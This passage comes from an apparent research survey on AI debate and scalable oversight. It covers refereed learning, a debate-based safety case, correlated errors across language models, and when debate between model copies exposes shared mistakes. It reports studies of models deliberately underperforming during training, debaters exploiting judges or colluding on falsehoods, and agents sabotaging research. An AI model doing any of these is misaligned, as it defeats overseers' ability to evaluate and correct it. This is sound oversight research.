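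Another approach is to do without an honest opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the assumption that one debater is truthful "particularly concerning" and design protocols with a single untrusted prover. One type works if changing a small fraction of the human judgements behind a result would not change the result. If that fraction is 1%, the verifier needs to check on the order of 100 judgements, however many there are. This condition resembles stability and excludes some tasks for the same reason, since spot checks are not enough when the result depends on every judgement.

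### Choosing the better of two models

In debate, the judge asks about one claim at a time. Refereed learning instead uses two provers to decide which of two models is more accurate overall. Canetti and colleagues assume that one prover is honest. The weak party, which they call the learner, can consult the ground truth, but this is expensive and may require a laboratory experiment.

The method uses only the inputs on which the two models disagree, since a mistake that both make adds equally to their error rates. These inputs may be too rare to find by random search, so the provers help the learner sample them, using a procedure that stops a cheating prover from skewing the sample. Each prover then reports what it claims is the true answer for each sampled input. If the provers contradict each other, the learner checks one disputed answer itself and trusts whichever prover was right for the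 remaining answers. It then chooses the model with fewer errors in the sample.

If every answer is either right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, then with high probability the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. For ε = 0.1, the sample contains on the order of 100 inputs, and the learner consults the ground truth only once. With other error measures and input frequencies, the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

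If the honest prover knows nothing about the models in advance, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the length of the input. An input of only 100 bits has more than 10³⁰ possible values. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid the exponential growth.

An honest prover in refereed learning has to report true answers as well as follow the rules, so the assumption is much stronger than in refereed delegation. Even then, the peanut error can go unnoticed. If one medical model gives the old advice and the other gives the new, the question can appear in the sample and count against the first, but it never appears if both give the old advice. The learner still chooses the better model but does not discover the mistake they share.

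### Whether training produces an honest debater

These theorems show that a good strategy exists, or that it would win if the debaters reached equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on what models can learn through debate, rather than only on which answers a judge can certify.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. They define honesty as "outputting correct answers", so a sincere mistake counts as dishonest. The argument has four main claims:

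1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developer keeps training the agent on debates about its new work.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

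The first claim needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models have not left untried any strategy that would earn them much more reward. Training reinforces only what a model does, so if a debater always withholds a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, its scores may level off as if it had reached equilibrium. In one of several tests that Buhl and colleagues suggest, the developer keeps training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. A model that sincerely believes the old peanut advice could pass this test as long as Bob never learns about the later trials.

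Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that the concern is realistic. They trained models to underperform deliberately during reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted the reinforcement learning while still performing well on related tasks.

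The second claim depends on the people whose judgements settle the debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but systematic errors would teach the agent to give wrong answers. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

The fourth claim is why the argument can tolerate some errors. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, twelve hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but argue that sabotaging the research would take many harmful actions in one run. The case would not cover an agent that could cause a disaster with a single action.

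The tolerance also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage needs 20 bad actions. The average run has one error. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But the same average could also come from 20 errors in 5% of runs and none in the rest. The developer would therefore need to bound the number of errors in a single run as well as the average. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, though Buhl and colleagues note that runs might still coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system.

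### Rewards for convincing the judge

One objection to debate training is that it rewards whatever convinces the judge, which may not be the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiments, a weaker model judged stronger ones, and the paper describes exploiting the judge's weaknesses as "the default outcome" of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters. The critic had difficulty learning to convince the judge of a true solution when its opponent had offered a flawed one. Pointing out mistakes and exploiting the judge's blind spots were both easier.

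Carro and colleagues found a similar tendency without doing any training. When they told models that the judge leaned towards a view the models did not hold, the models often chose to defend the judge's view. They rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge.

Debaters who know the truth may agree on a falsehood. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who announce their answers in turn. Each mainly wants the human to choose its answer, shares the credit with any others who gave the same one, and slightly prefers the human to be right. Consider the case with two debaters and two possible answers, when the false answer is a little easier to argue for. If the first debater tells the truth, the second can give the false answer and win alone. The first therefore gives the false answer, and the second does the same because it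 would lose by disagreeing. Since their answers match, no debate takes place. With three debaters and the same preferences, all tell the truth.

Defenders of debate reply that an opponent has a reason to expose any trick that works on the judge. Nobody has that incentive in ordinary training from a judge's feedback. The same experiments that showed how easily debaters exploit a judge also found that debate training reduced this compared with ordinary training from AI feedback. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which fits the claim that lying is harder. Their evidence is limited because the judge was another model and the questions had no agreed answers.

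The reply works best against a debater that knows it is misleading the judge. If a debater sincerely gives the old peanut advice, its opponent has to recognise the mistake to exploit it, and an opponent that is a copy of the same model may well believe the advice too.

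## How often language models make the same mistake

When a debater gives the old peanut advice, a copy of the same model can correct it only if the copy sometimes answers differently. Researchers can measure how often that happens by asking a model the same question many times. *Pass@k* is the share of questions on which at least one of k answers is correct. It equals 1 − E[θᵏ], where E[θᵏ] is the probability that all k answers are wrong. If "honest" means correct, pass@k directly measures how often the at-least-one-honest condition holds.

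### Repeated answers from one model

Pass@k rises with k, but more and more slowly. After k attempts, most of the unsolved questions are ones that the model gets right less than about once in k attempts, so further progress depends on how many questions have success rates near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of success rates p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, then for large k

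1 − pass@k ≈ C·k^(−α)

where C is a constant. Halving the share of unsolved questions then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. Suppose 40% of questions are still unsolved after 10 attempts and α is 0.5. Getting down to 20% takes 40 attempts, 10% takes 160 and 5% takes 640. If the model had the same success rate on every question, about 33 attempts would be enough to reach 5%. There may also be a hard core of questions that the model never gets right.

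A few attempts are weak evidence of what many would achieve. A model that fails 100 times in a row may have no chance of success or a chance of one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per question cannot determine pass@k for k above n, however many questions the test has, without an assumption about the shape of the distribution of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such predictions for 10,000 attempts, but could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000.

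Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a program that picks at random has a 94% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten attempts. A debater that guessed right may be unable to defend its answer, so pass@k on multiple-choice tests can greatly overstate how often a debate would have a capable honest side.

A model's repeated answers to the same question seem to be independent draws, as the difficulty-function model assumes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates. Once each question's average error was subtracted, the correlation between two answers from the same model was between −0.01 and 0.03. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a model's answers to different questions tended to be right or wrong together only if the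 questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed or worked examples, so a client who wants independent draws should vary both.

Drawing several answers independently is of little use if nearly all of them are the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 students who had each asked OpenAI models the same questions 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, every student who asked got a confident wrong answer, even though the students had written their own prompts. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the pattern was similar for Claude Opus 4.7 in a smaller test with ten answers per question. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong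 on 36% of those.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the answers?

Training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of questions it can solve at all. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. After training, it gets the first half right 95% of the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, but its pass@256, the share of questions it is expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

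*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines this reversal in reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. It compares pass@256 before and after training. A drop means that the model can solve a narrower range of questions, and a rise means a wider one, so a developer has to measure the effect for each model. Ding suspects that training on human feedback also concentrates a model's answers, which would explain why GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini without being more accurate. But the two models differ in other ways, so the cause can't be identified from these data.

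A developer who chooses a model for self-play debate by first-attempt accuracy alone could pick the trained model in the example over the original. That choice would remove almost all of the chance that at least one of two copies knows the answer to a hard question.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Using different models instead of copies of one model makes their errors less correlated, but still far from independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between separate samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

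Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

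The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers are estimated to give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and this rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. The same increase in accuracy adds only about five points on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

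Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is about 0.2. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. CAPA was higher in the bands with more accurate models.

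They also tested how similarity between models affects oversight. Nine models judged the free-text answers of other models, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. A debate between two different models can therefore still end in the wrong verdict if the judge is a third model that shares a debater's false belief.

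Newer models also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

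Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 67%. The expected rate was 31%, given how often each model picked each letter when wrong. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the excess for Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. The counts are small, though the models were usually confident in the answers they shared.

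### How often every model is wrong

The vote did worse than the best model, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, and a perfect referee needs only one right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 15 programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Open-ended questions would be a better test.

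Chen ran this comparison as part of a study of up to 67 models from 21 providers:

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| MATH-Hard | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Programming contests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| GPQA, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The 79 free-response questions had no such failures in multiple-choice form, so removing the options caused the failures. However, a panel of five language models graded the free responses, and models on such panels also make shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

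Some of the mathematics failures may also be grading errors. Chen lists MATH-500 among the tests that models have largely mastered, yet the best model scored only 83.6%. Chen also acknowledges that automatic grading depends on how the program extracts an answer. The true all-wrong probability could therefore be well below 5.2%. Sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of 3% to 8%.

Chen also shows why correlations between pairs of models cannot replace this measurement. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter, as if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, if the number of wrong models is always odd, or on none, if it is always even.

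On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would be wrong on 2.1% of questions, about two-fifths of the observed rate. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of language models and got worse as the groups grew. Chen attributes the gap to a set of questions that every language model gets wrong, like the common causes in the beta-factor model.

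### Agreement without shared training

These shared errors may arise partly because most developers train on much of the same public text. Models can also agree on wrong answers because of the test itself.

Models choose some wrong options more often than others. The chance rates that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues use assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If 80% of errors on a question went to one option and 10% to each of the other two, two unrelated models would agree on 66% of the questions they both got wrong, which is more than the average on HELM. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of reasoning about young children's nonverbal behaviour, shows that the way a wrong option is written affects how often models choose it. Each wrong option written by a Qwen model drew about 39% of errors, compared with 22% for the one written by an expert.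 The split was nearly the same for Qwen models as for others.

Models can also share a preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it was correct for a quarter of the questions. Ali found that, after overall skill, preferences for particular answer letters were the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, though this result depended mostly on one small model.

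The 87% figure from Colombia should be read with similar caution. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, measures the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option, and treats one third as an even spread across three wrong options. But when only two models miss a question and choose among those options at random, the share averages two thirds, and when only one model misses it, the share is always 100%. If Manrique and colleagues counted in the same way, their figure partly reflects questions that only a few models missed.

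The hardest questions show other ways a test can lead models to make the same mistake. Two asked about a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and another asked about a court ruling issued after their training data ended. The models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above". In one faulty question, an option read "thirty percent (10%)". A client's own question can have the same faults.

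Difficulty is harder to separate from shared training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of a panel of model judges almost exactly followed how many judges got each item wrong, and attributed this pattern to difficulty. Goel and colleagues also define a hard question as one that many models miss, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. By this definition, a question counts as hard even if the models miss it only because they all learned the same falsehood.

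*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This correlation can be high even when forecasts vary independently, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, three forecasters who always gave probabilities close to 50%, with small, independent random variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

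### What remains after the corrections

Tempting answer options cannot fully explain why models make the same mistakes, because their errors are also similar when they have no options to choose from. In the study of numerical estimates, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them hardly changed the shared error. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. The wording of a question could still cause shared errors if it leads models to make the same bad assumption.

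*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrects for some wrong options being more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Most pairs still agreed more often than this baseline predicted. However, if all 38 models learned the same falsehood from the same websites, the other 36 would favour the same wrong answer, and the baseline would remove the resulting agreement. The correction therefore leaves only the agreement beyond what models in general share.

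The same paper examines whether it is possible to predict which pairs of models will fail together. Companies seldom publish their training data, so the researchers inferred differences in how models produce text from the text itself. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much patterns in one model's answers helped a compression program shorten another's. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs with more different patterns shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but it was negative on all ten. Excess agreement was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. A client could use this measure to choose provers without seeing their training data, though the researchers have not yet tested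 whether groups chosen this way perform better.

### Isolating the effect of common data

Comparing existing models cannot separate the effect of training data from the effects of other things developers share. Goel and colleagues compared models built on the usual transformer architecture with a Falcon model built on an alternative called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the Mamba model was most similar to the Falcon transformer, with a CAPA of 0.06. After tuning, every pair was more similar, and the Falcon transformer was closest to a Llama model from Meta, at 0.17. Similar tuning data or similar tuning methods could explain these changes.

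An experiment could settle why models make the same mistakes by training models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. Some pairs would share their training text but not their architecture, and others the reverse. Researchers could also plant a false claim, such as an invented drug dosage, in the training text of half the models. If those models later gave the false dosage and the others made scattered mistakes, the training text would be the cause. The test should use free-response questions, and experts should check the answer key. Training many large models would be expensive, but small ones could at least show the size of the effect.

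Researchers could also give the same questions to people. If people who miss a question choose the same wrong option as the models, the question's wording may be the cause. This would not be conclusive, because people wrote most of the text that models learn from and may have passed on their own misconceptions.

### Do more accurate models still agree more?

Goel and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier. A faulty answer key could produce the trend they found. Suppose two unconnected models answer four-option questions, and the key is wrong for 2% of them. If both models are 60% accurate, they give the same answer on about 35% of the questions both are marked wrong on, close to the chance rate of a third. If both are 90% accurate, that figure rises to about 68%, because most of these shared errors are correct answers that the key marks as wrong. CAPA also rises, from about 0.01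 to 0.14. This effect doesn't require the models to share any training, and it grows as they improve.

The 2026 studies do not settle whether the trend continues. Manrique and colleagues found that the models grouped by ability more than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they also counted agreement on right answers, and two models that are 91% and 87% accurate must agree on at least 77% of questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge still made errors in the same places after a switch to each vendor's more capable models. The paper lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data are not enough to distinguish them. The evidence that newer models still share errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that models share errors more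 as they improve.

Shared errors can become rarer as models become more accurate, even if the models agree more often when both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share an error on 12% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, they share an error on 3.7% of all questions. A client who uses the better pair gets fewer wrong answers, but a smaller share of the pair's joint errors will lead to a dispute.

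## How debate between copies of one model can and cannot expose a shared error

In refereed delegation, a dispute begins only when servers report different results, so an error they all share goes unchallenged. A debate can start without disagreement because the developer assigns one copy of a model to defend an answer and a second copy to argue against it. The second copy is rewarded if it persuades the judge, which gives it an incentive to look for flaws in an answer it would have given itself.

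### Assigned sides and free answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes two procedures that are both called "debate". In judge-mediated debate, the debaters present arguments to a judge, who decides which answer is correct. In the other, several models answer freely, read one another's answers and revise their own, often finishing with a vote. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analyses a version of this second procedure that stops as soon as the models agree. If two copies of the medical model both start with the old peanut advice, the debate ends before either argues against it.

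When copies choose their own answers, debate can expose an error only if they happen to disagree. In the earlier example with a few very hard inputs, a second prover is wrong 81% of the time when the first is wrong, so on a yes-or-no question it would contradict a wrong answer only 19% of the time. A copy assigned to argue the opposite side contradicts the wrong answer every time, but this is useful only if it also finds a good reason why the answer is wrong.

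Assigning sides to debaters doesn't ensure that they keep to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement and another defend a false one. Developers train such models to be truthful, so the researchers worried that the two copies would drift towards the same position and only word it differently. To prevent this, they required each copy to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, both debaters could give the same answer, so a shared error could go unchallenged.

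### What an assigned opponent can find

Suppose someone asks a model whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% ends up where it started, and the model answers yes without working it out. A copy assigned to argue for no only needs to try a number, such as 100, which falls to 80 and then rises to 96. The judge can repeat the calculation. Both copies could do this arithmetic, and the assignment made one of them do it. Estornell and Liu cite evidence that language models are often better at evaluating answers than at producing them, so errors of this kind may be common.

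Other flaws take more work to find. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up. The first 40 values are all prime, so a model that tries a dozen of them may accept the claim. The opponent needs only one exception and can find it by searching up to n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The judge then only has to check one multiplication. If a search succeeds only sometimes, the opponent can repeat it. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts find the flaw 88% of the time. Repeating the search does not help against obfuscated arguments, where no feasible search finds the flaw.

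Debate also fails if both copies hold the same false belief. Suppose the medical model has never seen the peanut trials, and one copy has to argue for giving peanut early. It can correctly suggest that early exposure might teach the immune system to tolerate peanut, but the other copy will cite official guidance against it. The first copy may also invent a trial. If the judge believes it, the verdict is right, but the same copy could have invented a trial for a false answer just as easily. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, so two copies with the same false belief would both argue best for the wrong side. If they lack the fact but have no view, the opponent can at least point out that nobody has offered evidence.

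Sometimes neither side has the right answer, so a judge who must choose between them will be wrong. Suppose two copies debate the average speed of a driver who travels to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. One copy defends 45 km/h, and the other has to defend 50. The right answer is 40, because if the town is 60 km away, the driver covers 120 km in three hours. The second copy could refute 45 with this calculation, but that would also refute 50, so the copy would do better to attack 45 in some vaguer way.

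The developer can remove this conflict by asking the second copy only to show that 45 is wrong. But the judge still won't have the right answer unless the copy also proposes 40 and argues for it successfully. Critics had difficulty learning to do this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. According to the paper, this difficulty will probably limit how much debate can achieve.

A good objection can also fail because the judge shares the error. Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 99% of people, one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a patient tests positive. The first copy answers that the patient is 99% likely to be ill. Its opponent responds with a count for 100,000 people. Of the 100 who are ill, 99 test positive, and so do 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy. Only 99 of the 1,098 people with positive results are ill, or about 9%. The judge may have shared the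 first copy's intuition but can correct it by following the count. If the judge is mistaken about a fact, such as what the peanut trials found, no calculation will help, and a correct objection may lose.

### When a debate makes the answer worse

An illustrative model combines these cases. It assumes a yes-or-no question, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. The first copy is wrong with probability a. When it is wrong, the opponent finds a valid and decisive objection with probability d, and the judge accepts that objection with probability j. When the first copy is right, the opponent talks the judge out of the answer with probability f. Then

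Final error rate = a(1 − dj) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts the wrong answers that survive the debate, and the second counts the right answers that the judge abandons. With a = 0.2, j = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the final error rate is 0.16 if d = 0.5, which is better than the initial 0.2. If d = 0.2, the final error rate is 0.208, which is worse than having no debate.

Debate lowers the error rate only if adj > (1 − a)f. The table keeps j at 0.8 and f at 0.05:

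| Initial error rate | Final, d = 0.2 | Final, d = 0.5 | Final, d = 0.8 | Debate helps if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 25% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% | 56% |
| 5% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% | No value is high enough |

When a model is more accurate, its opponent has fewer errors to find and more right answers to argue the judge out of. At an initial error rate of 5%, this debate does more harm than good even if the opponent finds every flaw. The judge therefore has to improve along with the model. If f fell to 1%, debate would help whenever d exceeded about 24%.

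The average value of d also does not show which errors survive. Suppose 60% of the wrong answers are careless, with d = 0.8, and 40% come from a shared false belief, with d = 0.05. The average is 0.5, as in the first calculation, but the debate removes 64% of the careless errors and only 4% of the shared ones. The shared errors then make up 64% of the original errors that remain, up from 40%. In a second debate on those remaining errors, the opponent would find a decisive objection only 32% of the time.

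On an open question, the judge also needs a replacement for the answer it rejects. If the replacement is right half the time, dj in the formula becomes dj/2. With d = 0.5, the final error rate is then exactly 0.2, the same as without the debate.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post from the same team as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recommends two checks before using debate to label answers of a new kind. The critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge should respond to criticism by verifying the answer instead of taking the criticism on trust. The second check is essential when sides are assigned, because the opponent objects to every answer, right or wrong. A judge who believed every objection would reject all the right answers, making f equal to 1.

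### Equal skill and common blind spots

The main argument for using copies is that neither side can win by being the better debater. Suppose that being right is worth 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The debater with the right answer then wins 64% of the time against a copy of itself, but only 36% of the time against a different model that is 200 points stronger. A copy is also the only equally skilled opponent for the most capable model available.

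Equally skilled debaters can still misjudge their own arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models were overconfident when debating themselves, even though the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. A judge should therefore give little weight to how sure a debater sounds. Debates between copies can also give one side an unfair advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that when the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour the one who spoke second. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and showed each debate's arguments in both orders.

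The main argument against using copies is that they share blind spots, which lowers d on the errors where the client most needs an opponent. A different model may have information about the peanut trials. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls mixing models a "universal antidote" that consistently improves current methods, though those methods mostly have models discuss their answers freely. In Estornell and Liu's tests with small models, however, mixed groups beat the better of the two single-model groups in only one of 24 comparisons, and most scored between the two. An opponent with different but much more limited knowledge can be a worse choice than a copy.

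Copies might also share an interest in leaving some errors unexposed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes both sides really oppose each other, whereas advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge. A reward for winning discourages this, since each copy gains by exposing the other, but only if the copies value the reward more than what they would gain by staying silent. Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that debaters are not holding back good counterarguments.

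Debaters can also become uninformative without any such interest. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied agents trained on prover-estimator games, whose rules were meant to reward informative arguments. The agents instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing useful.

### Theories of shared misconceptions and shared knowledge

Estornell and Liu explain mathematically why free discussion tends to entrench a shared error. In their framework, a model first infers a *concept*, the idea behind the question, and then writes an answer that fits it. If c stands for a possible concept, a model that has read the other answers gives a new one with probability

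P(new answer) ∝ Σ_c P(new answer | c) · P(question | c) · P(c) · Π_j P(answer_j | c)

The last factor contains one term for each answer the model has read. Suppose a copy assigns equal odds to the old peanut advice and the new, and an answer recommending delay is three times as likely if the old advice is right. One such answer moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the old advice, and five move them to 243 to 1. That much confidence might be justified if the answers came from five doctors who had studied separate evidence, but it isn't justified when they come from five copies of one model, because the copies share the same training.

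Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of debate will change the most likely concept approaches zero. They define a misconception as a false concept that, according to the model, fits more than half of the relevant questions better than the true one does. The group's expected accuracy falls with each additional member that has the same misconception. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group abruptly develops a collective bias once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold, which depends on their initial bias and on how randomly they choose their words.

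One of Estornell and Liu's remedies passes on only the answers that differ most from one another. This makes a dissenting answer more visible, but it cannot help if no copy dissented. In another, a model lists the errors in each answer, refutes them and writes a corrected version, which is close to assigning a critic.

The theorems do not apply directly to debate with assigned sides, where the opponent gains nothing by conforming. But some sources of shared error affect both kinds of debate. According to *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), a leading question biases a model's idea of what the question is about. Two debaters that read the same leading question start with the same bias, whichever sides they argue.

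Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, calculates how much debate can gain from differences in knowledge. In this theory, each possible output is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each model can reach only the points in its own subspace. The judge scores an output by how far it extends in one preferred direction. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let η measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The two lie at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the best combined score, and the gain from debate is

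Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

If K = 0.8, the gain from debate is about 0.006 when η = 0.1 and 0.2 when η = 0.6, so with six times as much private knowledge, the gain is about 32 times as large. For copies, η = 0 and the gain is zero. Young concludes that using the same weights for both debaters eliminates the advantage of debate. Irving and colleagues had presented shared weights as an easy way to make the debaters equally capable.

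This conclusion depends on the assumption that each model, working alone, already finds the best output its knowledge allows. Such a model would never be careless about a price or stop a search too early, so the theory leaves out the errors a copy is best placed to expose. The theory describes the peanut case much better. Young also assumes that the judge scores perfectly, but acknowledges that real scoring rules are more complicated than a single direction.

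Different knowledge does not guarantee a better result either. Suppose two debaters each know half of the right answer. If both contribute their halves, the result scores 1. If both defend their own positions instead, it scores 0.6, and if only one contributes, 0.2. Each debater receives the score, plus a bonus if it defends its own position. With a bonus of 0.5, the first debater would get 1 by contributing and 1.1 by defending, so it defends, and its opponent then does the same. The debaters combine their knowledge only if the bonus is below 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6.

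Young suggests that combining knowledge may require debaters to compete less than they normally do, or to cooperate outright. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the conflict between persuading the judge and finding the truth. But under a cooperative procedure, a copy would lose its incentive to attack an answer it believes.

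### An opponent that cannot see the mistake

Even a copy that shares a false belief can sometimes help expose it. The original theory of debate requires the opponent to identify which part of an argument is wrong, but the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* only requires it to understand the argument well enough to pick out, by random sampling, parts that the conclusion depends on heavily.

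For example, the copy defending the old peanut advice might give ten reasons, nine of which make little difference. The tenth is that early exposure makes an allergy more likely. The opponent may share this error, but it can still identify that the conclusion depends on this claim, so it sends the claim to the judge. If the judge is an allergist who has read the trials, they will recognize the error even though neither debater detected it.

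Exposing the error then depends on the judge, who must know something that the models do not. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the human evaluators probably helped by knowing things that the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

### Judges who err in predictable places

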